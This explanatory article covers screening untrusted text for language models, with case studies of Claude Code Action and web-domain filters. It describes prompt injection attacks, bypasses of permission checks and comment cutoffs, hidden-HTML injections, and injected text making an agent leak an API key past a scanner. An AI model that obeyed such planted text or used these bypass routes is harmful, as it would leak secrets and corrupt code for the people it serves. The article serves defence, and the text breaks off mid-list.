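# Screening untrusted text before it reaches a language model: allow-lists, classifiers and LLM judges

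## Why systems screen text before a model reads it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Products such as ChatGPT wrap an LLM in ordinary software that gathers the material for an answer, including the user's question and often web pages, emails, documents or database records. Strangers can write to many of these sources, and some plant instructions there, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. Screening means checking such text before the model reads it and keeping some of it out.

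For example, a shopper might ask an assistant that summarises product pages whether a kettle in an online shop is any good. The page contains the maker's description, the price and forty customer reviews, and anyone with an account can add another review.

### How the context comes together

The software around the model, rather than the model itself, visits the shop and fetches the material. It then builds a single text, the *context*, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. For the kettle, the steps are roughly as follows.

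1. The software puts down the developer's standing instructions, the *system prompt*, which set out what the assistant is for and what it must not do.
2. It adds the user's request.
3. It fetches the page and converts it into something the model can read, often plain text, so that description, price and reviews come out as one long run of words.
4. It inserts that text into the context, usually with markers showing that it came from a web page.
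5. The model reads the lot and writes the summary.

Forty reviews fit easily in a prompt, but with a very large store of text, systems usually search first and insert only what looks relevant. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes this procedure. An embedding model turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), a search finds the stored passages with the nearest vectors, and the software adds them to the prompt without showing them to the user. The search selects passages by closeness in meaning, regardless of who wrote them.

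An *agent*, a system that takes actions as well as answering, repeats the cycle many times. The model calls a tool, such as a search or a mailbox, the software runs it, and the output is added to the context before the model's next step. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) lists five sources of an agent's instructions: the operator's system prompt, a configuration file, the user, tool results, and notes saved in an earlier session. The saved notes are easy to overlook, but a planted sentence that gets into one will return to the context in the next session.

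*Untrusted content* is text that someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered. On the kettle page, this includes every review and, strictly speaking, the shop's own description.

### One channel for instructions and data

Other systems have had this problem. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the network. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that a new standard, Signaling System 7, fixed this in the 1980s by putting the two on separate channels. Databases suffered from SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that parameterised queries prevent this because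 the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction.

A language model has no equivalent. David C writes that inside it there is only ever a "next token". *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) likewise notes that every token in the context, whoever wrote it, goes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network in which tokens draw on one another.

Chat formats wrap each stretch of text in a role tag (system, user, tool and so on), and some developers train their models to rank system messages above the user's and the user's above tool output. The tags help, but models also use other clues to identify who is speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the speaker and found that style outweighed the tag, so models tend to represent text that sounds like the user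 as the user's, even inside a tool result.

The order of instructions matters as well. Laddha and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) short instructions that could not all be followed in one reply, and varied only how each one arrived. When two instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share was only 23% to 63%. When a policy placed first in the system message, where operators normally put their rules, conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later line more often. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed the policy more often, at least when they picked a side. At most 2.9% of the replies that picked a side flagged the conflict or hedged. These were plain one-line instructions with no attempt to deceive, so the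 results reflect ordinary confusion rather than resistance to attack, and hosted commercial models may behave differently. Still, the kettle reviews arrive late in the context, where models often follow an instruction over an earlier one.

Models have become much better at ignoring instructions that turn up in the wrong place, but this is a learned tendency and not fully reliable. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

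### Indirect prompt injection

*Indirect prompt injection* means instructions planted in content that a model reads while doing its user's task. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people pictured the attacker as a user trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that an attacker doesn't have to use the chatbot, because a system that retrieves text will fetch the attacker's words on its own, and they compared processing such text to running arbitrary code. The products they tested, including Bing's GPT-4 chat, are no longer current, but screening still tries to block this kind of attack.

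The forty-first review on the kettle page is the attack. It might praise the kettle for two lines and then address any AI reading it. The harm depends on what the assistant can do. If it only writes summaries, the user gets a distorted summary. If it can also send email or spend money, David C advises designers to assume the worst case and treat the attacker as having direct access to those tools.

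Website operators also plant instructions, and do so more often than reviewers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found planted instructions on a very small share of the web pages they searched. They traced 81% of the instances in their main sample to the sites' own operators. Across the whole study, many of the instructions aimed to protect a site's content or expose automated visitors. Commenters and other users accounted for under 2% of instances. Their share is larger when counted by website, because one operator can put the same text on thousands of pages. User comments were the source on 81 of the 285 affected sites.

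### What a gate can go by, and what it can do

A *gate* is any rule or model that decides whether a piece of content enters the context. It can decide based on who wrote the text, where the text sits, or what the text says. For the kettle, a rule about authors might admit only reviews from confirmed buyers, while a rule about position might admit the description and exclude the whole review section. Neither rule depends on what a review says, so an attacker can't get past them by changing the wording. However, both rules also exclude honest reviewers, and a confirmed buyer can still be malicious.

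Screening text by what it says keeps more of the page but requires a much harder judgement. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks now resemble social engineering more than blunt commands, and that filters classifying inputs as malicious or regular do not usually catch fully developed attacks. Detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. For some data, an easier option is to restrict the form. A field that accepts only a star rating from one to five, for example, cannot contain an instruction. NVIDIA suggests limiting the length of entries, parsing them and converting them to another format.

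Once it has decided, a gate can admit the text, drop it, cut out a part, or hold it for a person to look at. The common kinds are these:

- An *allow-list* admits only named authors, sites or page parts and drops the rest.
- An *exclusion list* drops named authors, sites or page parts and admits the rest.
- A *classifier* is a model trained to give a text a score for how likely it is to contain an injection. Its operator picks a *threshold*, and any score above that counts as "injection".
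- An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model with a prompt asking whether a text contains an injection. It is also, awkwardly, a language model reading untrusted content.
- A *sanitiser* is a program or model that removes part of a text and passes on the remainder.

An allow-list keeps out a new reviewer whom nobody has thought about, while an exclusion list lets that reviewer in. Lists of forbidden phrases have the same weakness, only worse, and David C warns against relying on them because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

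### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can err by letting an injection through or by flagging a harmless text. The *detection rate* is the share of injected texts it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts it flags. Neither rate alone is enough to judge a gate, since one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless texts, so a fair comparison gives each gate's detection rate at the same false-positive rate.

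Khodayari and colleagues encountered the second error on a large scale. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and got 27,860 matches, but their checks found that only 12,075 were real injections. Tutorials, documentation, source code and news stories about prompt injection all contain the same phrases. More than half the matches were false alarms, even though the search wrongly flagged fewer than two addresses in 100,000. When attacks are rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. A phrase search also can't show how many injections used other words.

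### Failing open and failing closed

A gate can also simply stop working. It *fails open* if it then lets everything through and *fails closed* if it lets nothing through.

Suppose an exclusion list drops the part of the kettle page labelled "customer reviews". If the shop's designers change that label to "what buyers think", the rule matches nothing and all forty reviews go in. The summaries look the same as before, so the developer may learn of the failure only after an attack. If an allow-list admits only the part labelled "description" and the designers change that label, the assistant has nothing to summarise. This is a nuisance, but users will probably report it the same day. An allow-list can still admit a review if the shop starts printing its favourite one inside the description.

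Classifiers and judges do not depend on page labels in this way, but they can break down in other ways. The service may time out, the text may be longer than the classifier can take, or the judge may return a paragraph where the software expects a yes or a no. The developer has to decide beforehand what the system does in these cases. These breakdowns are different from wrong answers, such as a low score for a deceptive review, where the classifier is still running as built.

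### The other defences

Gates are one of several kinds of defence, and not the one security engineers rely on most. David C wants designers to rely more on fixed limits to what a system can do than on keeping bad text away from the model. Another approach is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. The LLMON method, for instance, wraps instructions and data in separately numbered blocks and trains the model to carry out an instruction only when an explicit call names it. Training has made models more resistant to attack. The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to that date on an external injection benchmark. A third approach is to limit the damage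 from attacks that succeed. According to OpenAI, safety training defeats most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT, and when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, a further check either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

The most ambitious designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans. The best-known is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains clearly. One model, the planner, receives only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only extracted values, such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks those tags and allows or refuses the call. *On the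 Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally states the resulting guarantee that an injection cannot add a call to the plan. It also identifies leaks. For example, an attacker who can see the arguments of refused requests may learn private information from them.

The design makes systems somewhat less useful. It handles tasks poorly when their steps are written in the untrusted text, and it is even harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner is not allowed to see it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having the planner write branches in advance for every situation it could foresee. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on a benchmark of realistic computer tasks. They stress that the design guarantees which actions can run and in what order,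 but not that the values passing through the plan are true.

The plan for the kettle is to fetch the page, have the second model summarise it, and show the result. The forty-first review cannot make the assistant send an email, because the plan has no such step. But the second model still reads that review, so the review can distort the summary.

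## Choosing whose GitHub comments are read

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project keeps its files in a *repository*. People report bugs in *issues*, propose code changes in *pull requests*, and discuss both in comments. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue or comment in a public repository, but only people with *write access*, mostly the project's maintainers, can change the code.

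With Anthropic's Claude Code Action, a maintainer can write "@claude" and a request in a GitHub comment, and the Claude model answers or starts changing the code. The Action runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automatic jobs. A file in the repository, the *workflow*, specifies which events start a job, and GitHub runs the job on a temporary machine, the *runner*. Microsoft, whose Threat Intelligence team published a study of the Action in June 2026, describes it as a wrapper that reads the event, fetches the issue or pull request, builds the prompt and passes it to the software that drives Claude.

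An injection can do more harm here than on the kettle page. The runner often holds secrets, such as the key used to bill the project for Claude and a token that lets the job act on GitHub. An attacker who took control of Claude might steal those secrets or slip code into software that other people install. As a safeguard, when someone tags Claude, it normally puts its changes on a separate branch and leaves it to a person to open the pull request.

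The Action screens a discussion thread in four ways before adding it to Claude's context. It checks who is starting the run, filters comments by author if the project has set up a list, strips out text that readers of the web page cannot see, and drops comments written or edited after the trigger.

### Who may start a run

Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, lists two checks on the account that triggers an event. The account must have write access to the repository if the event is on an issue or pull request. It must also belong to a human, whatever the event, which keeps bots from triggering Claude in a loop. The run fails if the account fails either check.

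Projects can relax both checks. The setting `allowed_non_write_users` takes a list of usernames, or an asterisk for everyone. Anthropic's documentation page *Security* marks this setting as risky and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as ones that label new issues. `allowed_bots` does the same for bots, and the Action does not check whether a listed bot has any rights in the repository. Developers who build on the simpler underlying component, claude-code-base-action, get no permission check.

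Some projects add their own condition to the workflow file. GitHub labels each author by their relation to the repository (owner, member, collaborator and so on), and the condition can use this label to prevent the job from starting for outsiders, so that it never receives its secrets. The condition has to check the person who triggered the workflow, though. When a maintainer assigns an outsider's issue to Claude, the label on the issue describes the outsider, so a condition based on that label would block the maintainer's request.

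The Action's own check had a similar fault until January 2026. Security researcher RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the function that looked up write access first checked whether the account's name ended in "[bot]", the ending GitHub gives to GitHub Apps. If it did, the function let the account through without checking its permissions. A GitHub App is a program with its own identity on the site, and the Action's developers seem to have trusted Apps because a repository's administrators choose which ones to install. But anyone can create an App, install it on their own repository, and use it to open issues on any public repository, including those where nobody has installed it.

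In the mode where a maintainer tags Claude, a second check queried GitHub to confirm that the account belonged to a person, which stopped the attack. The automation mode, in which a workflow supplies its own prompt and runs without anyone tagging Claude, lacked that check. Anthropic ran such a workflow in the Action's own repository. According to RyotaK, an attacker could have taken over that repository and, through it, every project that depended on the Action.

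RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the human check to the automation mode. Anthropic rated the flaws in RyotaK's report 7.8 out of 10 for severity. The pull request for the fix, *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode* (2026), also affected a workflow in kernel-patches/vmtest, a repository for testing the Linux kernel. Its developers had unknowingly relied on the bug and had to adapt the workflow.

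Even a perfect check on who starts a run does not screen the text Claude reads. According to Anthropic's *Usage* page, Claude sees the full context of a pull request, including any comments. A maintainer who asks Claude to fix a bug that a stranger reported brings the stranger's words into a run that has the maintainer's authority.

### Whose comments go in

The `include_comments_by_actor` setting is an allow-list of usernames, and `exclude_comments_by_actor` is an exclusion list. Both accept `*[bot]` to match all bot accounts. An account that matches both lists is excluded. The allow-list is empty by default, which allows everyone, so comments aren't filtered by author unless a project changes these settings.

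An outside contributor, ranyhb (2026), proposed the lists in *feat: add actor-based comment filtering to GitHub data fetching* to save money, because automated comments were filling up pull requests. ranyhb claims that in a thread with 70 bot comments and 10 human ones, excluding the bots cuts the tokens by 88%. But that figure is the share of comments removed, so it would hold for tokens only if bot comments were as long on average as human ones. Anthropic merged the change on 27 January 2026. Its security page now recommends the allow-list for public repositories to reduce exposure to untrusted text, and still presents the exclusion list as a way to reduce noise.

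Suppose Maya, a project maintainer, opens an issue about a crash when exporting files. By three in the afternoon, the thread has five comments.

1. At 14:10 Maya names the function she suspects.
2. At 14:20 Oskar, an outsider, describes a workaround and adds a sentence telling AI tools to do something else.
3. At 14:30 a new bot account, `loghelper[bot]`, posts an error log. Nobody on the project knows who runs it.
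4. At 14:40 Maya quotes Oskar's comment in full and asks whether anyone can reproduce the crash.
5. At 14:50 Chen, who also has write access, posts some test results.

At 15:00 Maya writes a comment asking Claude to fix the crash. At 15:01, while the job is starting, Chen edits the test results. The Action fetches the thread at 15:02. The table shows what reaches Claude under six configurations, assuming every filter works as Anthropic documents it.

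| Setting | Maya | Oskar | New bot | Maya quoting Oskar | Chen, edited late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists empty | in | in | in | in | out |
| Include `maya, chen` | in | out | out | in | out |
| Include `maya, *[bot]` | in | out | in | in | out |
| Exclude `dependabot[bot], renovate[bot]` | in | in | in | in | out |
| Exclude `*[bot]` | in | in | out | in | out |
| Include `maya, loghelper[bot]`; exclude `*[bot]` | in | out | out | in | out |

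The time cutoff applies regardless of author, so it removes Chen's comment in every row, even where the list names Chen. Claude loses the test results even if the edit only corrected a typo.

The exclusion list has no effect on this thread because it names only Dependabot and Renovate, two familiar bots that propose updates to a project's software dependencies, and neither has commented. Nobody could have listed `loghelper[bot]` before it appeared. Excluding `*[bot]` catches the new bot, but the same wildcard is a poor choice for an allow-list because anyone can create a GitHub App, so it admits any stranger who creates one. Allowing every bot assumes that bots can be trusted, which is the same assumption that made the permission check fail.

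Recognising bots has also been unreliable. On 18 August 2026 Anthropic's developers merged a fix that makes the comment filters identify bots by the account type in GitHub's data. When the filters miss a bot, an allow-list meant to admit it leaves out its comments, while an exclusion list meant to block it lets them through.

### Quoted words and other ways round the lists

The fourth comment, in which Maya quotes Oskar, passes under all six settings. The lists compare the username on a comment with the names in the workflow, and that username identifies who posted the text, even if someone else wrote it. An author rule could keep out Oskar's sentence only by blocking Maya's comments too.

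Maintainers routinely paste other people's text into their comments for good reasons, such as quoting a bug report to answer it or sharing an error message that a user emailed. It is reasonable to trust Maya to change the code, because she will think before she does it. A username filter goes much further and trusts all the text she pastes, without anyone having decided that it should.

Bots copy even more text. Two automated commits in other projects mention ranyhb's pull request, and nearly all of their text is release notes, changelogs and commit titles from the packages they update. A project that puts a dependency bot on its allow-list therefore admits text by the developers of every package it uses, who may be honest but whom the project has not chosen.

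An issue can also keep its author's name after someone else has changed the text. GitHub lets accounts with enough permission edit other people's issues, and RyotaK showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker would trick a loosely configured workflow into revealing a token that can edit issues, then use it to rewrite an issue that a maintainer had opened. The permission check would still treat the maintainer as the author. Anthropic had published the loose configuration as its example for sorting new issues, and many projects copied it. RyotaK reports that attackers exploited variants of the misconfiguration before the article came out, including one at Cline, a maker of AI coding tools, on 17 February 2026.

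Anthropic documents the lists as filters on comments, so a project should not expect them to remove an issue's opening description or the code in a pull request. That text needs separate attention. If Oskar had opened the issue, Maya would have been asking Claude to act on his description.

ranyhb added the filters to the function that the Action uses to gather a thread for the prompt. But some automated workflows tell Claude to fetch an issue with a tool after the run has started, as Anthropic's workflow for sorting its own issues did when RyotaK examined it. Tool output does not pass through these filters, so the lists give no protection there unless the tool applies its own filter.

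Outsiders could also reach Claude through files. Claude reads a project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which sets out its coding rules, on every run, and an outsider's pull request could propose a new version of it. The Action therefore restores the project's configuration from the base branch, the version that the maintainers have already accepted. This rule depends on where the file comes from, so it applies however the outsider words it. Anthropic also warns against workflows that load the outsider's whole version of the code into the main working directory before Claude starts. It advises putting those files in a subdirectory if Claude needs them.

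### Stripping hidden text

GitHub comments are written in Markdown, a simple formatting notation that can also contain HTML, the language of web pages. Some of this source text is hidden when GitHub displays the comment, but a model that reads the source also receives the hidden parts.

Microsoft found an attempt to exploit this in a public repository while examining AI workflows from several vendors. Someone had opened an issue with instructions inside an HTML comment, which browsers do not display, so a maintainer reading the issue on the website would have seen nothing odd. Microsoft does not report how often such attempts occur or how many succeed.

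Claude Code Action has a sanitiser for text of this kind. It removes the following:

- HTML comments
- invisible characters
- the *alt text* of images, which describes a picture for people who cannot see it
- hidden HTML attributes, meaning extra settings inside a tag that do not show on the page
- HTML entities, which are codes that stand for characters

Removing these brings Claude's version of the thread closer to the one a maintainer sees, so a maintainer who reads the thread before tagging Claude has a fair chance of spotting an attack. It loses little useful text, although alt text sometimes matters because a reporter's description of a screenshot may be the only written account of the bug.

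The sanitiser in effect works from a list of known hiding places, and Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that new techniques may emerge. The attackers behind EchoLeak, for instance, got past a filter in Microsoft 365 Copilot by writing a link in a form the filter did not cover. Anthropic advises maintainers to look at the raw source of anything an outside contributor has written before letting Claude process it. This is sound advice, but maintainers who follow it must do by hand, every time, what the sanitiser is supposed to do automatically.

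GitHub's developers had worked on the same problem a year earlier. GitHub runs a server that gives AI agents access to issues and pull requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In June 2025 one of its developers, SamMorrowDrums, proposed that the server filter hidden characters out of public issues, comments and pull requests. SamMorrowDrums wrote that this would make any attempt at prompt injection visible, so that a person approving the agent's actions one at a time could see it and refuse, but would not prevent injection. For agents that run unattended, SamMorrowDrums advised treating everything the server returns as potentially hostile.

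Claude Code Action runs mostly unattended, with nobody approving each step once a job has started. The sanitiser helps only if someone read the thread beforehand, and nobody does so in a workflow that responds automatically to every new issue.

Many attacks use only visible text. To test the flaw in the permission check, RyotaK wrote a fully visible issue description that resembled an error message from the tool Claude was using. Claude mistook it for a real error and tried to recover from it. Microsoft found another visible attack in a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where a different AI bot handled new issues. The attack was disguised as a request to add "diagnostic telemetry". The bot found the right file, added malicious code and opened a pull request. If a maintainer had merged it, the documentation site would have sent visitors' login tokens to the attacker. Microsoft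 believes that the attacker was using the copy to rehearse.

In that case the bot's output was hidden in an image tag that readers of the finished page would not see. The request was visible, so a sanitiser on the input had nothing to remove.

### The cutoff after the trigger

Comments can change between a maintainer's request and the moment the Action fetches the thread. Without a cutoff, Oskar could post something harmless, wait for Maya to tag Claude, and then replace his comment, so that Claude would read a different version from the one Maya read.

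The Action therefore keeps only comments that were written and last edited before the triggering event, according to the commit message that introduced the check in the *Claude Code Action* repository. By version 1.0.157, the cutoff also covered pull request reviews and reviewers' comments on particular lines of code, according to the notes of OCDevel, a programming podcast. After RyotaK's report, Anthropic extended the protection to issues edited after the trigger, which blocks the attack on a maintainer's issue described above.

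The "graceful degradation" promised in the same commit message may mean that the gate fails open when the Action cannot determine when the trigger happened. This is worth checking, even though most software should keep running when a piece of data is missing.

Choosing the wrong time is worse, because the gate then appears to work normally. Amartya Jha of the security company CodeAnt AI described such a case in August 2026 in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*. The flaw affects workflows in which a maintainer starts Claude by labelling an issue. GitHub's *triage* role lets helpers who sort issues comment and manage labels but not change code, and the Action correctly blocks them from starting a run.

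For a comment, the triggering event carries its own time. For a label, the Action had to look the time up in the issue's history. It searched for events in which someone had applied a label of that name and took the most recent one, without checking that it was the event that had started the run, or even that the same person was behind it. Jha's test used this sequence:

- 10:01: a maintainer applies the label "claude", and the Action authorises a run.
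- 10:02: a triage helper posts a comment containing a value.
- 10:03: the helper removes the label and applies it again.

When the running job looked up its start time, it got 10:03, so the comment from 10:02 appeared to predate the trigger and went into the prompt. The permission check had used the maintainer's event, while the cutoff had used the helper's. Each worked as coded, but together they let someone who could not start a run add text to one that had already begun.

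Jha's team ran the Action's original code for the permission check, the time lookup and the prompt, and changed one thing at a time. The Action blocked the helper from starting a run directly. It left the comment out of the prompt when the history contained only the maintainer's label event, when the helper applied a label with a different name, and when the team altered the code to require both events to come from the same person. It included the comment only when the helper applied a second "claude" label. The results were the same in three consecutive runs, which makes the diagnosis of the cause convincing.

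In a second test, the maintainer's issue asked Claude to copy the latest approval value from the thread into a file and publish the change. When the cutoff had moved, the helper's value ended up in the file. The test used a local stand-in for the live Claude model, so it shows what the Action would allow, not how often a real model would copy the value. But a real model would have had little reason to refuse, because the helper's comment contained no instruction, only data that a legitimate task had asked for. A classifier looking for injected commands would probably have labeled it harmless.

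Anthropic validated the report on 13 August and rated the severity 7.5. The attack requires a project that uses label triggers, a helper who turns hostile, good timing and a task in which the added text matters. As of 24 August, Jha had no confirmation of a fixed version. The article recommends identifying the triggering event by a unique identifier where GitHub supplies one, and otherwise checking that the person behind the label event is the one who passed the permission check. It also recommends that the Action fail closed if more than one event could fit.

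An allow-list that admitted only the maintainer's comments would have kept the helper's comment out in the meantime, wherever the cutoff fell, because the two gates check different things. But a helper with the triage role is the sort of semi-trusted person a project might add to the list.

### When a hostile comment gets through

Any of these gates can let a hostile comment through, so much depends on what Claude can reach after reading one. Microsoft tested this in a laboratory setup open to users without write access. In that configuration, the Action removes secrets from the environment where Claude's shell commands run. Claude's file-reading tool lacked this isolation because it ran inside the main process. Claude could use it to open a system file that listed the process's settings, including the project's Anthropic key.

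GitHub's scanner blanks out credentials in logs and comments, but it recognises them by their usual pattern. Microsoft's injected text had Claude alter the key before writing it out, so the scanner missed it. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and six days later Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the tool's access to sensitive system files.

Anthropic has also limited how information can leave. RyotaK noticed that Claude could leak secrets through a command for viewing an issue, since the command accepted any web address, including one containing a secret. Anthropic put a wrapper around the command that accepts only a single issue number. This works better here than looking for suspicious addresses because a number, like a star rating, cannot contain arbitrary text. However, the wrapper protects only one command, and RyotaK counts about 50 separate flaws reported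 to Anthropic that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands of their choice.

Microsoft recommends a broader limit, the "Agents Rule of Two". A workflow should do at most two of these three things: process untrusted text, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. A run that Maya starts on a public thread breaks the rule if it has both a valuable key and permission to publish code. She could follow the rule by having Claude propose a fix in a job where the model can't reach any secrets.

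The rule is harder to follow for workflows that sort new issues from strangers, which are also the ones that need it most. Anthropic's documentation presents labelling as a suitable use of the setting that admits everyone, because the job needs only permission to edit issues. RyotaK objects that this permission still lets an attacker rewrite or delete other people's issues, and that the job needs the project's Anthropic key to run. RyotaK advises leaving the setting off, even for a job that only applies labels.

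## Choosing which sites and which parts of a page are read

GitHub puts a username on every comment, so a gate there can filter comments by author. Most web pages have no such label. A system that reads the open web can instead admit only certain sites, identified by domain name, or only certain parts of each page, identified by markup. Neither rule depends on the wording of the text, and a site's owner can rearrange the markup at any time without notice.

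### Lists of allowed and blocked domains

Anthropic and OpenAI offer web tools to developers who build on their models. A search tool takes a query and returns results, and a fetch tool takes a web address and returns the text of the page. A developer can give these tools a list of domains to allow or a list of domains to exclude.

Anthropic's *Server tools*, a page of its developer documentation, explains how the entries match:

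| Entry | In web search | In web fetch |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | the site and all its subdomains | the same |
| `docs.example.com` | that subdomain only | the same |
| `example.com/blog` | addresses under that path | nothing |
| `*.example.com` | error | error |

The third row is easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer wants Claude to read a shop's help pages but not its forum. If the developer allows only the help pages' path, search works as intended, but fetch opens nothing. If the developer blocks the forum's path instead, search leaves out the forum, but fetch will still open every page of it. An older version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* page listed paths as supported, so lists from that time may well contain entries that match nothing.

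A malformed allow-list entry gives the developer an error straight away, but a misspelt domain that is still a valid name does not. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a search without matches returns an empty list, so a typo in an allow-list gives the same result as a topic nobody has written about.

OpenAI's *Web search* describes similar rules. The allow-list and block-list can each hold up to 100 domains, and an entry covers its subdomains. The lists work only with the current search tool in the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface, and not with the older preview tool. Anthropic rejects a request that contains both lists, while OpenAI's sample code sends both. The sample allows five medical sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The block-list is redundant, since the allow-list already excludes every other site, but the three blocked sites are notable because the public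 writes nearly everything on them.

A list of allowed or blocked sites is worth testing. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases. The number varied from 5 to 65 between runs. Someone else could not reproduce the problem, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs. This is weak evidence of a fault in OpenAI's tool, but the test is a good one because the tool can return the address of every page it consulted, and a developer can compare those addresses with the list after each run.

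### Look-alike names and redirects

Whoever registers `example.com` controls every name that ends in `.example.com` and can put anything in front. Software should therefore compare domain names from the end, not the beginning.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could fetch pages from a built-in set of trusted domains, such as the one for Python's documentation, without asking the user. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) records that the program checked only whether an address started with a trusted name, so an attacker could get their own domain treated as trusted by putting a trusted name in front of it. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111. A correct check compares the end of the name and requires a dot before the match, because otherwise `notexample.com` would pass as `example.com`.

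Other look-alike domains swap in letters from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "а", which looks the same as the Latin one but makes a different domain. The older Anthropic page warns that such names can get past domain filters, partly because programs differ in how they convert unusual characters. People are probably a weaker point than the software, since an administrator may paste the wrong version into an allow-list, or a user may approve it when prompted. An exclusion list won't block a look-alike that nobody thought to add. Anthropic advises using plain ASCII names, which leave out accented and non-Latin letters, where possible.

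A web server can redirect a request to another address, so a gate that checks only the first address may approve one site and receive text from another. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, Claude Code, a coding agent, automatically followed redirects that stayed on the same host. If a redirect led to a different host, the agent received the new address and had to make a fresh request. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, has a stricter rule in the version for companies that run Claude through another provider. According to Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*, that version checks every redirect target against the allow-list before it sends the request.

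The two Anthropic products also interpret entries differently. In Claude Desktop, `*.example.com` covers the subdomains but not `example.com` itself. The developer tools reject that entry and treat a bare `example.com` as covering both the domain and its subdomains. Administrators who copy a list from one product to the other should check each entry.

In its coding sessions, Claude Desktop checks with an Anthropic server whether a domain is on the company's blocklist, and blocks the fetch if it can't complete the lookup. An administrator can turn this check off.

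### What comes in with an approved domain

A domain entry identifies who runs a site, but on many sites other people write most of the text. If a developer allows a shop's domain, the entry admits the customer reviews on a product page along with the manufacturer's description. The entry also covers subdomains automatically. Some hosting services give every customer a subdomain, so one entry for such a service admits all of its customers' sites.

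In the live-web survey mentioned earlier, Khodayari and colleagues measured how much of this third-party material contains planted instructions. Apart from comments, content that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job postings and marketplace listings, accounted for 2,124 injections, all on 25 sites. Well-known sites generally had lower injection rates, and rates rose sharply beyond the 100,000 most popular domains. But job boards, shops and web hosts had elevated rates even near the top of the ranking. An allow-list of famous sites would probably reduce the number of injections an agent encounters, but it would help least on sites where many strangers post.

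An attacker can also use a well-known site to get data out. GitLab's advisory database describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, in which planted instructions could make the agent fetch files that the attacker had put on Hugging Face, a reputable site where people share AI models. The pattern of fetches could carry private information.

Anthropic's developer tools limit this kind of leak with another rule. According to the newer version of the *Web fetch tool* page, Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so it cannot compose a new address with a secret inside. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, called this the most protective part of the design, but noted that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, which makes any address in that text fetchable. He considered a domain allow-list much stronger, provided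 that none of the listed domains can leak data, though ensuring this "turns out to be a tricky proposition".

In Claude Desktop, the allow-list covers fetches and the agent's shell commands, but not web search. If a company uses its own search server, the application accepts up to ten results, each with a snippet of up to 600 characters. A snippet of that length can easily contain an instruction, and it can come from a site the agent is not allowed to fetch. Restricting one fetch tool also does not restrict other tools the agent could use instead, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns about command-line download programs.

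A URL path can separate a site's blog from its forum, but readers' comments on a blog post normally share the post's address. To admit the post without the comments, a system has to look inside the page.

### How extractors separate an article from its comments

Web designers can give each block of HTML a *class*, a name that they use for styling. A comment section often has a class such as "comments", but this is only a convention, and HTML has no element reserved for reader comments. The HTML standard suggests marking up each comment as an `article` nested inside the main `article`, so a rule that keeps everything in the main `article` may keep the comments too.

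Readability, an open-source library from Mozilla, is the code behind Firefox's Reader View, which shows an article without the clutter around it. Many developers also use it to prepare pages for language models. Its code works roughly like this:

1. It removes scripts and style sheets, and skips blocks that carry one of the standard markers for hidden content.
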